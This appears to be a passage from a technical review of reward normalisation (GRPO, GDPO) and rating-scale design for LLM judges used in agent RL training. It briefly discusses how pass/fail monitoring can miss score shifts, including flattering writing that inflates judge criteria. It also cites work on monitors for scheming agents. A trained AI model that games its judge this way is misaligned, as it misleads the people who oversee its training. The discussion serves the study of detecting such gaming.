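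GRPO amplifies a given score difference by a factor that grows without limit as RV shrinks, but the share of the score variance that is noise can't exceed 1. That share is σ² / RV, and RV already includes the judge's noise because it is the variance of the observed scores. With σ² at 0.3 again, noise makes up 38% of the variance in groups like the Taobao one, 55% in groups with two 4s and two 3s, and all of it when the runs are equally good.

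Leaving out the division causes a different problem. Wang and colleagues also prove that the unnormalised gradient from the reward is at most proportional to √RV, the square root of the reward variance. The penalty for moving away from the reference model and the bonus for varied output don't shrink with the reward variance, so they dominate the update on tasks where it is small. These two terms push every answer the same way regardless of the task. According to Wang and colleagues, this is how agents come to write reasoning that sounds varied but ignores the input.

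Wang and colleagues' remedy is to discard the tasks with the least reward variance at each step. To test it, they trained four agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each on a different quarter of the tasks ranked by variance. The agents solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of the puzzles, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. A program computed those rewards, so high variance mostly meant real differences between attempts. A noisy judge also produces variance, and the filter can't distinguish it from variance caused by real differences. When they made the moves in another game increasingly random, the filter's benefit disappeared at 80% randomness.

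The best theoretical argument for keeping the division assumes there is no such noise. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that the division acts as a separate step size for each task. When the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a task, the reward variance is low, and they prove that the task's objective curves less, so training can safely take a larger step. Their proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1 from a deterministic check and an exactly known gradient. A judge that gives a 3 to only one of four equally good runs breaks both assumptions, and the larger step then goes in a random direction. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. In its experiments, removing the division improved results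 with noisy rewards but made little difference with exact pass/fail rewards, which supports only the claim about harm.

### GDPO: normalising each reward separately

The format example went wrong because GRPO adds the rewards before it normalises them. Liu and colleagues reverse the order in GDPO, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. For reward k and run i, with weights w_k chosen by the designer:

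A_k,i = (r_k,i − mean_k) / sd_k

S_i = w_1·A_1,i + … + w_n·A_n,i

Final advantage = (S_i − mean of S) / (sd of S + ε)

The top line uses the mean and standard deviation of reward k within the rollout group. The bottom line uses the mean and standard deviation across every run in the training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. When Liu and colleagues left out this batch step, training sometimes failed to converge. Ichihara and colleagues had earlier proposed normalising each reward separately in the same way, without the batch step, and proved that stretching or shifting any of the rewards leaves the order of the runs unchanged.

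So under GDPO, dividing the judge's score by 4 is harmless even with a format reward beside it. Before the batch step and with equal weights, the four runs in the earlier example get −0.47, +1.21, −0.06 and −0.69 with or without the division. The perfect run no longer ties with the failed one, but it still ranks below the run that the judge scored 1, because being the only badly formatted run lowers its total by 1.73. Halving the weight on formatting would lift it to second place, so the designer still has to decide how much weight to give formatting.

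GDPO also keeps information that is lost by adding up the rewards first. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO gives runs with equal totals the same advantage, however they earned them. Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss with two runs and two pass/fail rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 give GRPO advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. GDPO gives the same advantages in the first case but −1.41 and +1.41 in the second, where the better run passed both checks. Another of their examples doesn't work as described. Three runs get 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised rewards cancel, so GDPO gives all three runs an advantage of zero, not the nonzero advantages that Liu and colleagues describe.

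Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tasks where a program could check every reward. The accuracy and format values in the table are averages over five training runs.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
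| | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |

In mathematics, with rewards for correctness and length, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on AIME by 6.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, and it produced fewer overlong answers. GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few of the other mathematics benchmarks. In coding with three rewards, the two methods solved about the same number of problems, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and were less often too long. Ye and colleagues found that separate normalisation also beat GRPO for image captions, where language models supplied the rewards for correctness, coverage and writing quality.

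### The cost of a noisy reward

Dividing each reward by its own spread gives every reward that varies equal influence, apart from its weight. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect multiplies reward k by w_k / sd_k on each task, so each unit of a reward counts more when the reward varies less, and GDPO amplifies the variation even if it is noise.

The judge's earlier scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0 can be combined with a conciseness score between 0 and 1. Suppose the four runs are equally concise, but the judge returns 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. In a plain sum with the main score divided by 4, the totals are 1.50, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.52, and the extra 0.02 doesn't affect the ranking. Under GDPO, the 0.02 raises the last run's advantage by as much as a complete failure of conciseness would lower it. The combined advantages before the batch step are +0.69, +0.06, −1.21 and +0.47. The run that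 achieved nothing has the second-highest advantage, well above that of the run that nearly finished the task.

The same thing happens with a rare formatting error. If three Mobile-R1 runs are perfectly formatted and the fourth has one malformed step in ten, the fourth run's normalised format reward is −1.73, the same as if every step had been malformed.

A noisy reward can also contribute most of a batch's update, even when it has the same weight as an accurate one. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that a reward's influence under GDPO is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. An accurate pass/fail reward on hard tasks may vary in only a few groups, because most attempts fail, while a noisy reward varies in nearly all of them.

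Separate normalisation can also protect training from noise when the noisy reward has the larger spread. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a simple choice among 50 options, using three rewards that measured the same underlying value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO followed the noisiest reward and learned slowly or not at all from the others. Separate normalisation reduced the noisiest reward to an equal share and found better options faster. The damage a noisy reward does grows with its range in a plain sum, but is the same at any range in GDPO.

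A designer who knows that one dimension is unreliable can give it a low weight, or count it only when the task succeeded. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes drawn from training logs, recommends this kind of success condition after four attempts at separate normalisation failed to beat a baseline that used one. Some of those attempts crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against separate normalisation.

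GDPO does not protect against one-level errors when the only reward is a single number from a judge. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shows that GDPO's advantages in this case are GRPO's multiplied by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number of groups whose runs didn't all get the same score. If all the runs tie in half of the groups, the advantage of the misjudged run in the 4, 4, 4, 3 group goes from −1.73 under GRPO to −2.45 under GDPO.

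## Theory: how the number of levels affects noise and ties

Gu and colleagues say that five levels reduce the variance of their judge's scores. In a simple model, a coarser scale can reduce or increase the variance, depending on how noisy the judge is and where a run falls on the scale.

Suppose each run has a true quality q between 0 and 1. Each time the judge assesses the run, it produces a reading x = q + e, where e is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Thresholds cut the range from 0 to 1 into levels, and the judge reports only the level that contains x. Its chance of reporting level k or higher is

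P(level ≥ k) = Φ((q − t_k) / σ)

where t_k is the threshold at the bottom of level k and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians use the same idea for survey answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", as *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* explains. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a close relative of this model to seven language-model judges.

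### Rounding can add variance

With five equal bins, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A run of quality 0.5 sits in the middle of the central bin. If σ is 0.08, the error exceeds 0.1 in either direction about 21% of the time, which moves the reading into another bin and changes the score by 0.25. The variance of the score is therefore about 0.21 × 0.25², or 0.013, which is about twice the raw reading's variance of 0.08², or 0.0064.

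Part of the increase occurs because the labels are 0.25 apart while the bins are 0.2 wide. Correcting for that lowers the variance to 0.0085, which is still higher than without rounding.

| Quality of the run | σ | Variance of the raw reading | Variance of the five-level score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, middle of a bin | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.013 |
| 0.6, on a threshold | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.017 |
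| 0.5, middle of a bin | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.00005 |
| 0.6, on a threshold | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.016 |

With the less noisy judge, rounding removes nearly all the variance when the underlying score is in the middle of a bin. When the score is on a threshold between bins, rounding makes the variance about 17 times larger, because even a tiny error can change the rounded score by 0.25.

The larger σ is roughly in line with the human check of Mobile-R1's judge, GPT-4o. If runs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.08 puts about a quarter of them in the wrong bin. GPT-4o was one level off on 30% of runs, which would correspond to a σ of about 0.09 if all its errors were random noise.

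Averaged over evenly spread runs, the variance of a score with K levels is approximately

σ / ((K − 1)√π)

as long as σ is small compared with the width of a bin. Adding levels adds thresholds where the score can flip, but each flip is smaller, and the second effect is stronger. GRPO rescales every group, so the more useful figure is the share of the score variance that is noise. At a σ of 0.08 it is about 18% for pass/fail, 14% for three levels, 10% for five and 7% for the raw reading.

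In this model, more levels mean less noise, with diminishing returns. The model assumes that σ is the same on every scale, which may be false. A judge could well be less consistent on a 100-point scale without anchors than on a five-level scale with a description of each level. Gu and colleagues' claim holds only if something like that is true, or if most runs fall well inside their levels.

### When coarse levels remove noise

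A scale with few levels works best when quality falls into a few distinct classes. For example, a shopping cart either contains the right phone or doesn't, so small differences in how a judge assesses two correct carts are noise.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, make this argument about reward models, networks that give an answer a continuous score. They asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a question with several correct answers. One reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, which was lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who had won nothing that year. Training on such scores would teach a policy to prefer some correct answers to others for no good reason.

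The proof assumes that answers fall into two quality classes and that the noise is always less than half the gap between them. Scoring answers by a threshold midway between the classes then ranks every good answer above every bad one and gives equally good answers the same score. The continuous score can't do both, and its average on these two measures is at most 5/6 even if small differences are treated as ties.

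In practice, nobody knows where the midpoint is. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the noise in each score by running the reward model several times with random parts switched off, then group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, grouping raised the share of pairs of equally good answers that tied from 42.4% to 52.5% for one reward model. The share of unequal pairs in the right order fell only slightly, from 99.2% to 97.4%. Splitting the scores at their median instead produced more correct ties (60.4%) but put only 67.6% of unequal pairs in the right order.

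They also trained a policy with GRPO on the grouped scores. It did clearly better than a policy trained on the raw scores in 10 of 24 comparisons and clearly worse in none. This supports using levels that adapt to the answers being compared. A rubric with five fixed levels uses the same thresholds on every task, and some of them will put nearly identical runs in different levels.

### How often a group ties

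The other drawback of a coarse scale is that runs tie more often. If a judge gives level j to a share p_j of a task's runs, and the scores are independent, the chance that all G runs in a rollout group receive the same score is the sum of p_j^G over the levels. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for agents that receive credit for completed subtasks. For pass/fail scores with a pass rate of p, the chance is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

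| Scores in a group of four | Chance that all four tie |
| --- | --- |
| Pass/fail, 50% pass rate | 12.5% |
| Pass/fail, 80% pass rate | 41% |
| Pass/fail, 10% pass rate | 66% |
| Five levels, used equally often | 0.8% |
| Five levels, one with 80% of scores and 5% for each of the others | 41% |

Five levels can nearly eliminate ties, but if one level takes 80% of the scores, a group ties about as often as it would under pass/fail with an 80% pass rate. Splitting the remaining 20% among four levels makes almost no difference, because few groups have no scores at the common level.

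For pass/fail scores, a pass rate of 50% gives the fewest ties, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. On hard tasks, a larger group makes ties less likely but requires many more runs. At a 10% pass rate, it takes 20 runs to bring the chance of a tie below 12.5%, which is the chance with four runs at a 50% pass rate. If every run fails, pass/fail scores tie however large the group is, but partial credit can still separate the runs if some got further than others. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) proves that, with GRPO, a correct graded reward preserves the ranking among imperfect outputs, while a pass/fail reward loses it.

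Several yes/no criteria can also produce a graded score. Four independent criteria, each met half the time, give totals from 0 to 4 and a 2.8% chance that four runs all tie. If the criteria always pass or fail together, the chance goes back up to 12.5%. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) breaks some of the remaining ties by looking at which criteria a run met. Its model estimates how difficult each criterion is and finds the level of quality that best explains each run's passes and failures. In a test that let criteria differ only in difficulty, the model separated 83.3% of pairs with equal totals on medical questions and 39.3% on science questions. Those separations could be wrong if the difficulty estimates are inaccurate or the criteria don't all measure the same quality.

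The table underestimates how often groups tie in real training, because runs of the same task often succeed or fail together. The formula should use the pass rate for that task under the conditions its runs share. If an agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half, its overall pass rate is 50% but every group ties. Tran, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Measure First, Then Allocate*, fitted a correlation of about 0.78 between the outcomes of a tool-using agent's runs of the same task. For groups of five with a 50% pass rate, this correlation raises the chance of a tie from 6% to 77%. In their training logs, 85% of groups tied.

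Some ties are correct, though, because equally good runs should receive the same score. With four runs of quality 0.5 and a σ of 0.08, the five-level judge gives all four the same score only 39% of the time. With a σ of 0.03, it does so in nearly every group, unless the runs' quality is on a threshold between two levels, in which case it does so 12.5% of the time. A low tie rate isn't evidence of a good scale, since a judge that scored at random would also rarely tie.

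### Levels offered and levels used

The tie formula depends only on how often the judge uses each level, so a ten-level scale on which every run gets a 7 or an 8 is effectively a two-level scale for training.

Language models often use scales this way. Choi and colleagues warn that one judge might use all five points of a scale while another uses only three. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated answers from 1 to 10. The answers that GPT-4 preferred often scored above 8, and the ones it rejected scored only slightly lower, so ties were common. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' ratings with workers' ratings, and one judge gave almost everything an 8.

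Finer scales don't necessarily help, because judges favour round numbers. On a 99-level scale, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five about 18 times the probability of the numbers next to it, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a judge used only ten values, all multiples of five, to score 2,100 responses for alignment, and gave more than four fifths of the responses either 20 or 30.

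The number of levels a judge uses therefore matters more than the number it is offered. For GRPO, the relevant number is how many levels the judge uses within a rollout group, which may be smaller than the number it uses across a whole dataset.

### What equal spacing assumes

So far, the levels have had equal widths and evenly spaced scores, but an ordinal scale guarantees neither. *A method for ordinal outcomes* quotes the psychologist S. S. Stevens's definition, under which changing the labels leaves an ordinal scale unchanged as long as the levels stay in the same order. So 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 4 are equally good labels for the same five levels.

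Subtracting or averaging ratings requires levels that are evenly spaced as well as ordered. GRPO's advantage calculation treats every one-level difference as equal, and so does averaging repeated judge calls, where a 2 and a 4 give the same result as two 3s.

Suppose two phone runs finish the task neatly, one finishes by a roundabout route, and one stops before the end. The judge scores them 4, 4, 3 and 2. A designer who thinks finishing matters far more than taking the shortest route could relabel level 3 as 3.5.

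| Run | Original label | Advantage | New label | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neat finish | 4 | +0.90 | 4 | +0.76 |
| Neat finish | 4 | +0.90 | 4 | +0.76 |
| Roundabout finish | 3 | −0.30 | 3.5 | +0.15 |
| Unfinished | 2 | −1.51 | 2 | −1.68 |

The order is the same, but training now makes the roundabout run more likely rather than less. The judge's ratings can't show which labels are right, because the choice depends on how much the designer values finishing the task compared with doing it efficiently. Some designers choose unevenly spaced labels on purpose. The four-level scale in *CoRPO* (2025) uses −2, −1, 1 and 2, so moving from −1 to 1 counts twice as much as any other step.

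The same problem affects comparisons between policies. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) points out that an effect can look substantial under one set of labels and disappear under another. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced can reverse an estimated effect, and that collecting more data won't fix this.

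Researchers can estimate the widths of the levels from a judge's scores. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) shows how, using simulated grades on a 1 to 10 scale. The widest level was 1.82 units wide and the narrowest 0.62, so a run could need almost three times as much improvement to gain a point in one part of the scale as in another. The units come from the graders' noise, so graders rarely confuse a wide level with both of its neighbours. The widths give some information about how finely the scale measures quality, but not about how much a user would pay for the improvement.

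*GOPO* (2026) avoids labels by using only the ranking within a group. The best run gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. Relabelling then has no effect, but the method still assumes that ranks are equally spaced, so a run slightly worse than the rest gets the same −2 as one that failed completely.

### What pass/fail hides

The case against pass/fail verdicts so far is that they tie too often and flip too abruptly. Cole's argument in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) is instead about what someone can learn from a judge's verdicts while a policy is training. Cole also treats a verdict as a hidden score compared with a threshold, and asks which changes in the hidden scores leave every verdict the same.

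Suppose a run passes if it scores above 0.6. One policy's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another's with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Both policies pass 16% of the time, but the first mostly produces near misses, while many of the second's runs fall far below the threshold. Doubling every score's distance from the threshold turns the first distribution into the second, a change Cole calls a stretch. Stretching never moves a score across the threshold, so it can't be detected from pass/fail verdicts, however many are collected.

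Adding a middle grade for scores between 0.3 and 0.6 distinguishes the two policies, because the first scores below 0.3 only 2% of the time and the second does so 31% of the time. In general, each threshold gives one equation, so it takes two thresholds to determine both a mean and a standard deviation. Cole proves the same for several criteria judged together. For each pass/fail criterion, the scores could be stretched in one way without the observer detecting it, even if the observer knows which criteria pass together. A third grade on that criterion makes the stretch detectable.

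The proof assumes that scores are normally distributed and that thresholds stay fixed. If the scores aren't normally distributed, a third grade still makes some changes detectable, but others can go undetected because they occur within a single grade.

To test the idea, Cole trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. A larger model judged every answer on seven criteria. Cole estimated the thresholds and the distribution of hidden scores from 8,192 early answers per subject, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. In all 14 cases (seven criteria in each of two subjects), the pass/fail verdicts stayed identical, as the theorem requires, while the three-grade verdicts changed. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time, at a 5%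 false alarm rate. This is a best case, because the test is given both distributions exactly, which a real monitor would not have.

Cole constructed these stretches, so the test doesn't show that training produces them. It also doesn't show that three grades make a better reward, since Cole didn't compare policies trained on three grades with ones trained on pass/fail.

Cole also predicts how verdicts should change under honest improvement, assuming that one shared factor, something like general competence, drives all the criteria, so that real progress changes them together. On MATH and SciBench, this predicted the change in verdicts better than assuming no change, though its errors were well above sampling noise. On HealthBench, which Cole scored on four criteria, it did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that varied clinical tasks may improve separate criteria instead of a shared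 factor. The theorem about stretches doesn't depend on the shared factor, so this result doesn't undermine it. A more serious worry is that the theorem needs the thresholds to stay fixed, and they drifted by more than sampling noise on both MATH and SciBench.

Even a continuous score can't distinguish greater competence from a change that raises every criterion in proportion to its link with the shared factor. Flattering or confident writing might have this effect. Cole constructed two policies that had identical grades on every criterion, but their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Four searches through real outputs found no natural example. Detecting such a case would take outside evidence, such as known answers or an independent judge.

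Cole recommends at least three grades, such as "met", "partially met" and "not met", scored 1, 0.5 and 0. In the model, a fourth or fifth grade removes no further stretch and adds another threshold that has to stay fixed. Cole's judge gave the middle grade about 17% of the time overall but only 7% on one criterion, and the thresholds around a rarely used grade are hard to estimate. This argument is a reason to prefer Mobile-R1's five levels to pass/fail, but not to three levels.

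## Experiments that change the rating scale

The theoretical case for more levels assumes that a judge is equally noisy on every scale, and only experiments can check that assumption. The idea that five to seven levels are enough comes from research on questionnaires done long before language models existed.

### What the questionnaire research measured

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them answered everything again.

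| Number of levels | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between the two rounds | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.88 means that roughly 12% of the variance is noise. With nine levels the share falls to 6%, as the simple noise model predicts, but with 101 levels it rises to 10%. People may be less consistent on a very fine scale, but on the 101-level scale they also wrote a number instead of circling one. The correlation for five levels did not differ significantly from any of the others. The clearest result is that two, three and four levels did worse than eight or nine.

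Preston and Colman review earlier studies, which reached different conclusions about the best number of rating levels. Seven had been a popular answer since 1924, and the psychologist George Miller strengthened the case in 1956 by arguing that people can tell apart only about seven magnitudes of anything. But a large study in 1971 concluded that two levels might be enough.

All this work studied human raters. Preston and Colman measured whether people repeated their opinions of a place they remembered, and checked the validity of those ratings against each person's overall rating of the place rather than an outside standard. A language-model judge scoring a phone run has no memory of its previous answer, and there is no obvious reason for Miller's limit to apply to it.

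In *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?* (2008), Dawes compared the mean, spread and shape of survey answers on 5-, 7- and 10-point scales, because changing the scale might by itself raise or lower a company's satisfaction score. These measures don't show whether people would give the same answer twice. MeasuringU's *Do People Use All Response Options?* found that respondents used every option even on eleven-point questions, although other writers took Dawes's data as a sign that people leave parts of a long scale unused. Language-model judges often use only a few options, so they may gain less from a long scale than people do.

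### Scores from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test with language models. Twelve graduate students and six language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models) scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three rating ranges. The students used each range in a separate session, with sessions about a week or more apart.

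The table gives intraclass correlations of the type that counts a constant offset between raters as disagreement. Each value compares the average human score with the average judge score, except in the rows for agreement among people and among judges.

| | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People and judges, all 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
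| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Among people | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Among judges | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

The 0 to 5 range did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0 to 100 range did best on STS-B, and the 0 to 10 range did best on MT-Bench but worst on the other five. The best range also depended on the judge. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model agreed with people most on the 0 to 100 range, while the 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 ranges did about equally well for Gemini and Llama.

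The judges agreed with people least on the 0 to 10 scale, even though they agreed with one another most on it, by a small margin (0.950 against 0.944). This suggests that similar scores from several judges are not a good reason to choose a scale.

The gaps between ranges are also small for a sample of 150. A rough 95% interval around 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, which includes both of the other overall figures. The same items appear on all three ranges, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that interval suggests. But when Li and colleagues reran two of the judges at different temperatures (which control how random the output is), Gemini's agreement with people on the 0 to 100 range varied between 0.70 and 0.78, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst ranges overall.

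Each judge's scores also changed with the range, even after Li and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The average correlation across the three ranges was 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for chatbot answers, where Mistral's was 0.48. Li and colleagues attribute the changes to the range, but some may be ordinary noise, since the judges ran at temperature 1 and the study didn't compare two passes on the same range.

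The biggest limitation for the claim about five levels is that the raters could use fractions on every range, so the study tests the numeric range and not the number of levels. The 0 to 5 range may even have produced more distinct scores than the 0 to 10 range, because a judge that gives one decimal place has 51 possible scores between 0 and 5, while one that uses only whole numbers has 11 between 0 and 10.

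The statistic also counts differences in leniency, most of which have no effect in GRPO. The items were short texts, not agent runs. Runs are probably more like the summaries and chatbot answers than the pairs of sentences, and the judges agreed poorly with people on summaries and chatbot answers at every range.

*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) shows how much leniency can shift with the rating range. It used GPT-5-mini to score identical responses in thirteen formats and converted the results to a 100-point scale. Replacing the 0–5 range with either of the longer ranges changed most average scores by about two points or less, though one fell from 97.4 to 93.3. A shift like this would matter to a designer who rewards only runs above a fixed threshold.

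### Changing the number of levels

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of rating levels for judges that select training data. Three judges scored 15,406 candidate answers in five formats, including pass/fail, 1 to 5 and 0 to 100, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The judges' use of the 0 to 100 scale was equivalent to using only 7 to 12 levels equally often. That was still two to three times as many as for the 1 to 5 scale, so the longer scale did separate more answers.

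Pass/fail verdicts left a tie for the top score on 77% to 78% of prompts, so the choice among the tied answers had to be random. Kendall's τ_b, a common rank correlation, hides this problem. A related version, τ_a, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. τ_b uses a smaller divisor when there are ties. Suppose four answers have a clear true order, and a pass/fail judge passes the best two. It gets four of the six pairs right and ties the other two. A graded judge gets five right and one wrong. Both have a τ_a of 0.67, but τ_b is 0.82 for the pass/fail judge and 0.67 for the graded one. In the experiment, pass/fail had the highest τ_b of the formats but the lowest τ_a.

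Gondara and colleagues then fine-tuned 66 models on the selected data. Models trained on this data did better than models trained on randomly chosen data, but the researchers could not detect a difference between the formats. The models learned by imitating the selected answers, so these results don't show how the same ties would affect GRPO.

The evidence on agents is much thinner. In *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems*, Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026) graded an agent that forecasts share prices. Three judges from different companies read five-day records of its decisions and scored six dimensions in whole numbers from 1 to 5. The researchers rejected a 1 to 10 scale because the judges agreed less on it in preliminary tests and it added no diagnostic information.

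They report this in a single sentence, without agreement figures or the number of records. They do give figures for other design choices, such as a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.62 for a version with eight dimensions. It is unclear whether the 1 to 10 scale had descriptions as detailed as those on the 1 to 5 scale, and a difference in detail would by itself affect agreement. They also measured agreement between different judges, which favoured the wrong range in the larger study. The records were mostly logged numbers, such as thresholds and forecast errors, which have little in common with phone screenshots.

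*LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long office tasks, grades the same work on both a three-level and a five-level scale. In its example prompt, the judge grades a finished educational video, not the steps that produced it. Outside training, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) scored agents' runs for signs of misconduct and found that a 1 to 10 scale worked far better than a single yes/no verdict. Testing the claim in Mobile-R1 would require scoring the quality of runs from phone, browser or desktop agents repeatedly, on scales with different numbers of whole-number levels, and comparing the variance. There seems to be no 2026 experiment that does this.

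### Describing the levels

Mobile-R1's scale also differs from a bare 1 to 5 scale in having an anchor for each level, which may matter as much as the number of levels. *CogEvol* (2026) describes training models to produce slides and interactive lesson pages, with a vision-language judge scoring several dimensions from 0 to 5. When the judge's prompt did not describe the levels, scores clustered near the top.

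On 500 pages from a 27-billion-parameter model, the judge gave 91% the top score for scientific correctness with the old prompt and 3% with a revised prompt that included descriptions. The average correctness score fell from 4.88 to 3.54. The share of pages scoring 4 or 5 dropped on all six dimensions, from 97% to 65% for correctness and from 59% to 29% for layout.

The change should produce far fewer ties. *CogEvol* used groups of eight, and if scores were independent, the chance that all eight pages got the same correctness score would fall from about 47% to about 2%. Similarity between pages made for the same request would raise both figures. For slides, *CogEvol* also added a random ±0.03 to the advantages so that a tied group would still produce an update, but that update would be unrelated to quality.

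The rank correlation with human ratings of 128 pages rose from 0.67 to 0.74, a modest gain for a sample of this size. This result is more useful than the drop in scores, because lower scores are not better in themselves. The pages came from eight requests and two models of very different ability, so many of the comparisons were easy. The old and new prompts may also have differed in more than the descriptions. The test did not score pages repeatedly, so it measured the spread of the scores but not whether they were consistent when repeated.

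A rubric can also make scores less spread out. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models score AI-generated videos from 1 to 5, with and without a rubric that listed themes, weights and scoring tips. The rubric raised the standard deviation of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores across videos from 0.20 to 0.28 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.50 to 1.16. Gemini's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.56, although its scores were further below the human average.

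Qwen's wider scores were no more accurate. Although it could use decimals, it gave identical scores to both videos in 182 of 240 pairs without the rubric and 164 with it. Its accuracy at picking the video people preferred was 60% without the rubric and 58% with it, counting each tie as half right.

Tang and colleagues had more success against ties by changing how they read the score. Instead of using the number that the model writes, they took the probability it assigned to each level and calculated the average:

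score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

If the model gives 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the score is 4.4. Without a rubric, using this weighted average left one tied pair out of 240 and raised accuracy to 79%. Adding the rubric almost doubled the spread of the scores, from 0.26 to 0.47, but lowered accuracy to 75%. The rubric didn't make the scores steadier either, since a video's score varied across three rewordings of the instructions by 0.18 of the overall standard deviation without the rubric and 0.20 with it.

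A five-level scale can yield a nearly continuous score if the designer can see the model's probabilities for each level, which providers of closed models often do not reveal. The spread of a judge's scores is a poor guide to their quality, so a designer who rewrites anchors until the scores fill the scale still needs to check that the ranking has improved.

### Ranking runs instead of scoring them

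GRPO needs only a comparison within each group, so a judge could rank the runs directly instead of assigning levels. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compared ranking with rating by levels on LunarLander, a simulation in which a small neural network learns to land a spacecraft. Yu took 279 moments from different stages of training, each with several attempts from the same starting state, and wrote a text description of how each attempt continued. These sets of attempts are closer to a rollout group than anything in the other experiments.

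Two Gemini judges scored each of the 2,046 descriptions from 0 to 10, ranked the descriptions in each group, and compared some in pairs. The table shows how often each method agreed with the simulation's reward, counting a tie as half right.

| Judge | Scoring | Ranking the group | Comparing two | Pairs tied by the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
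| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

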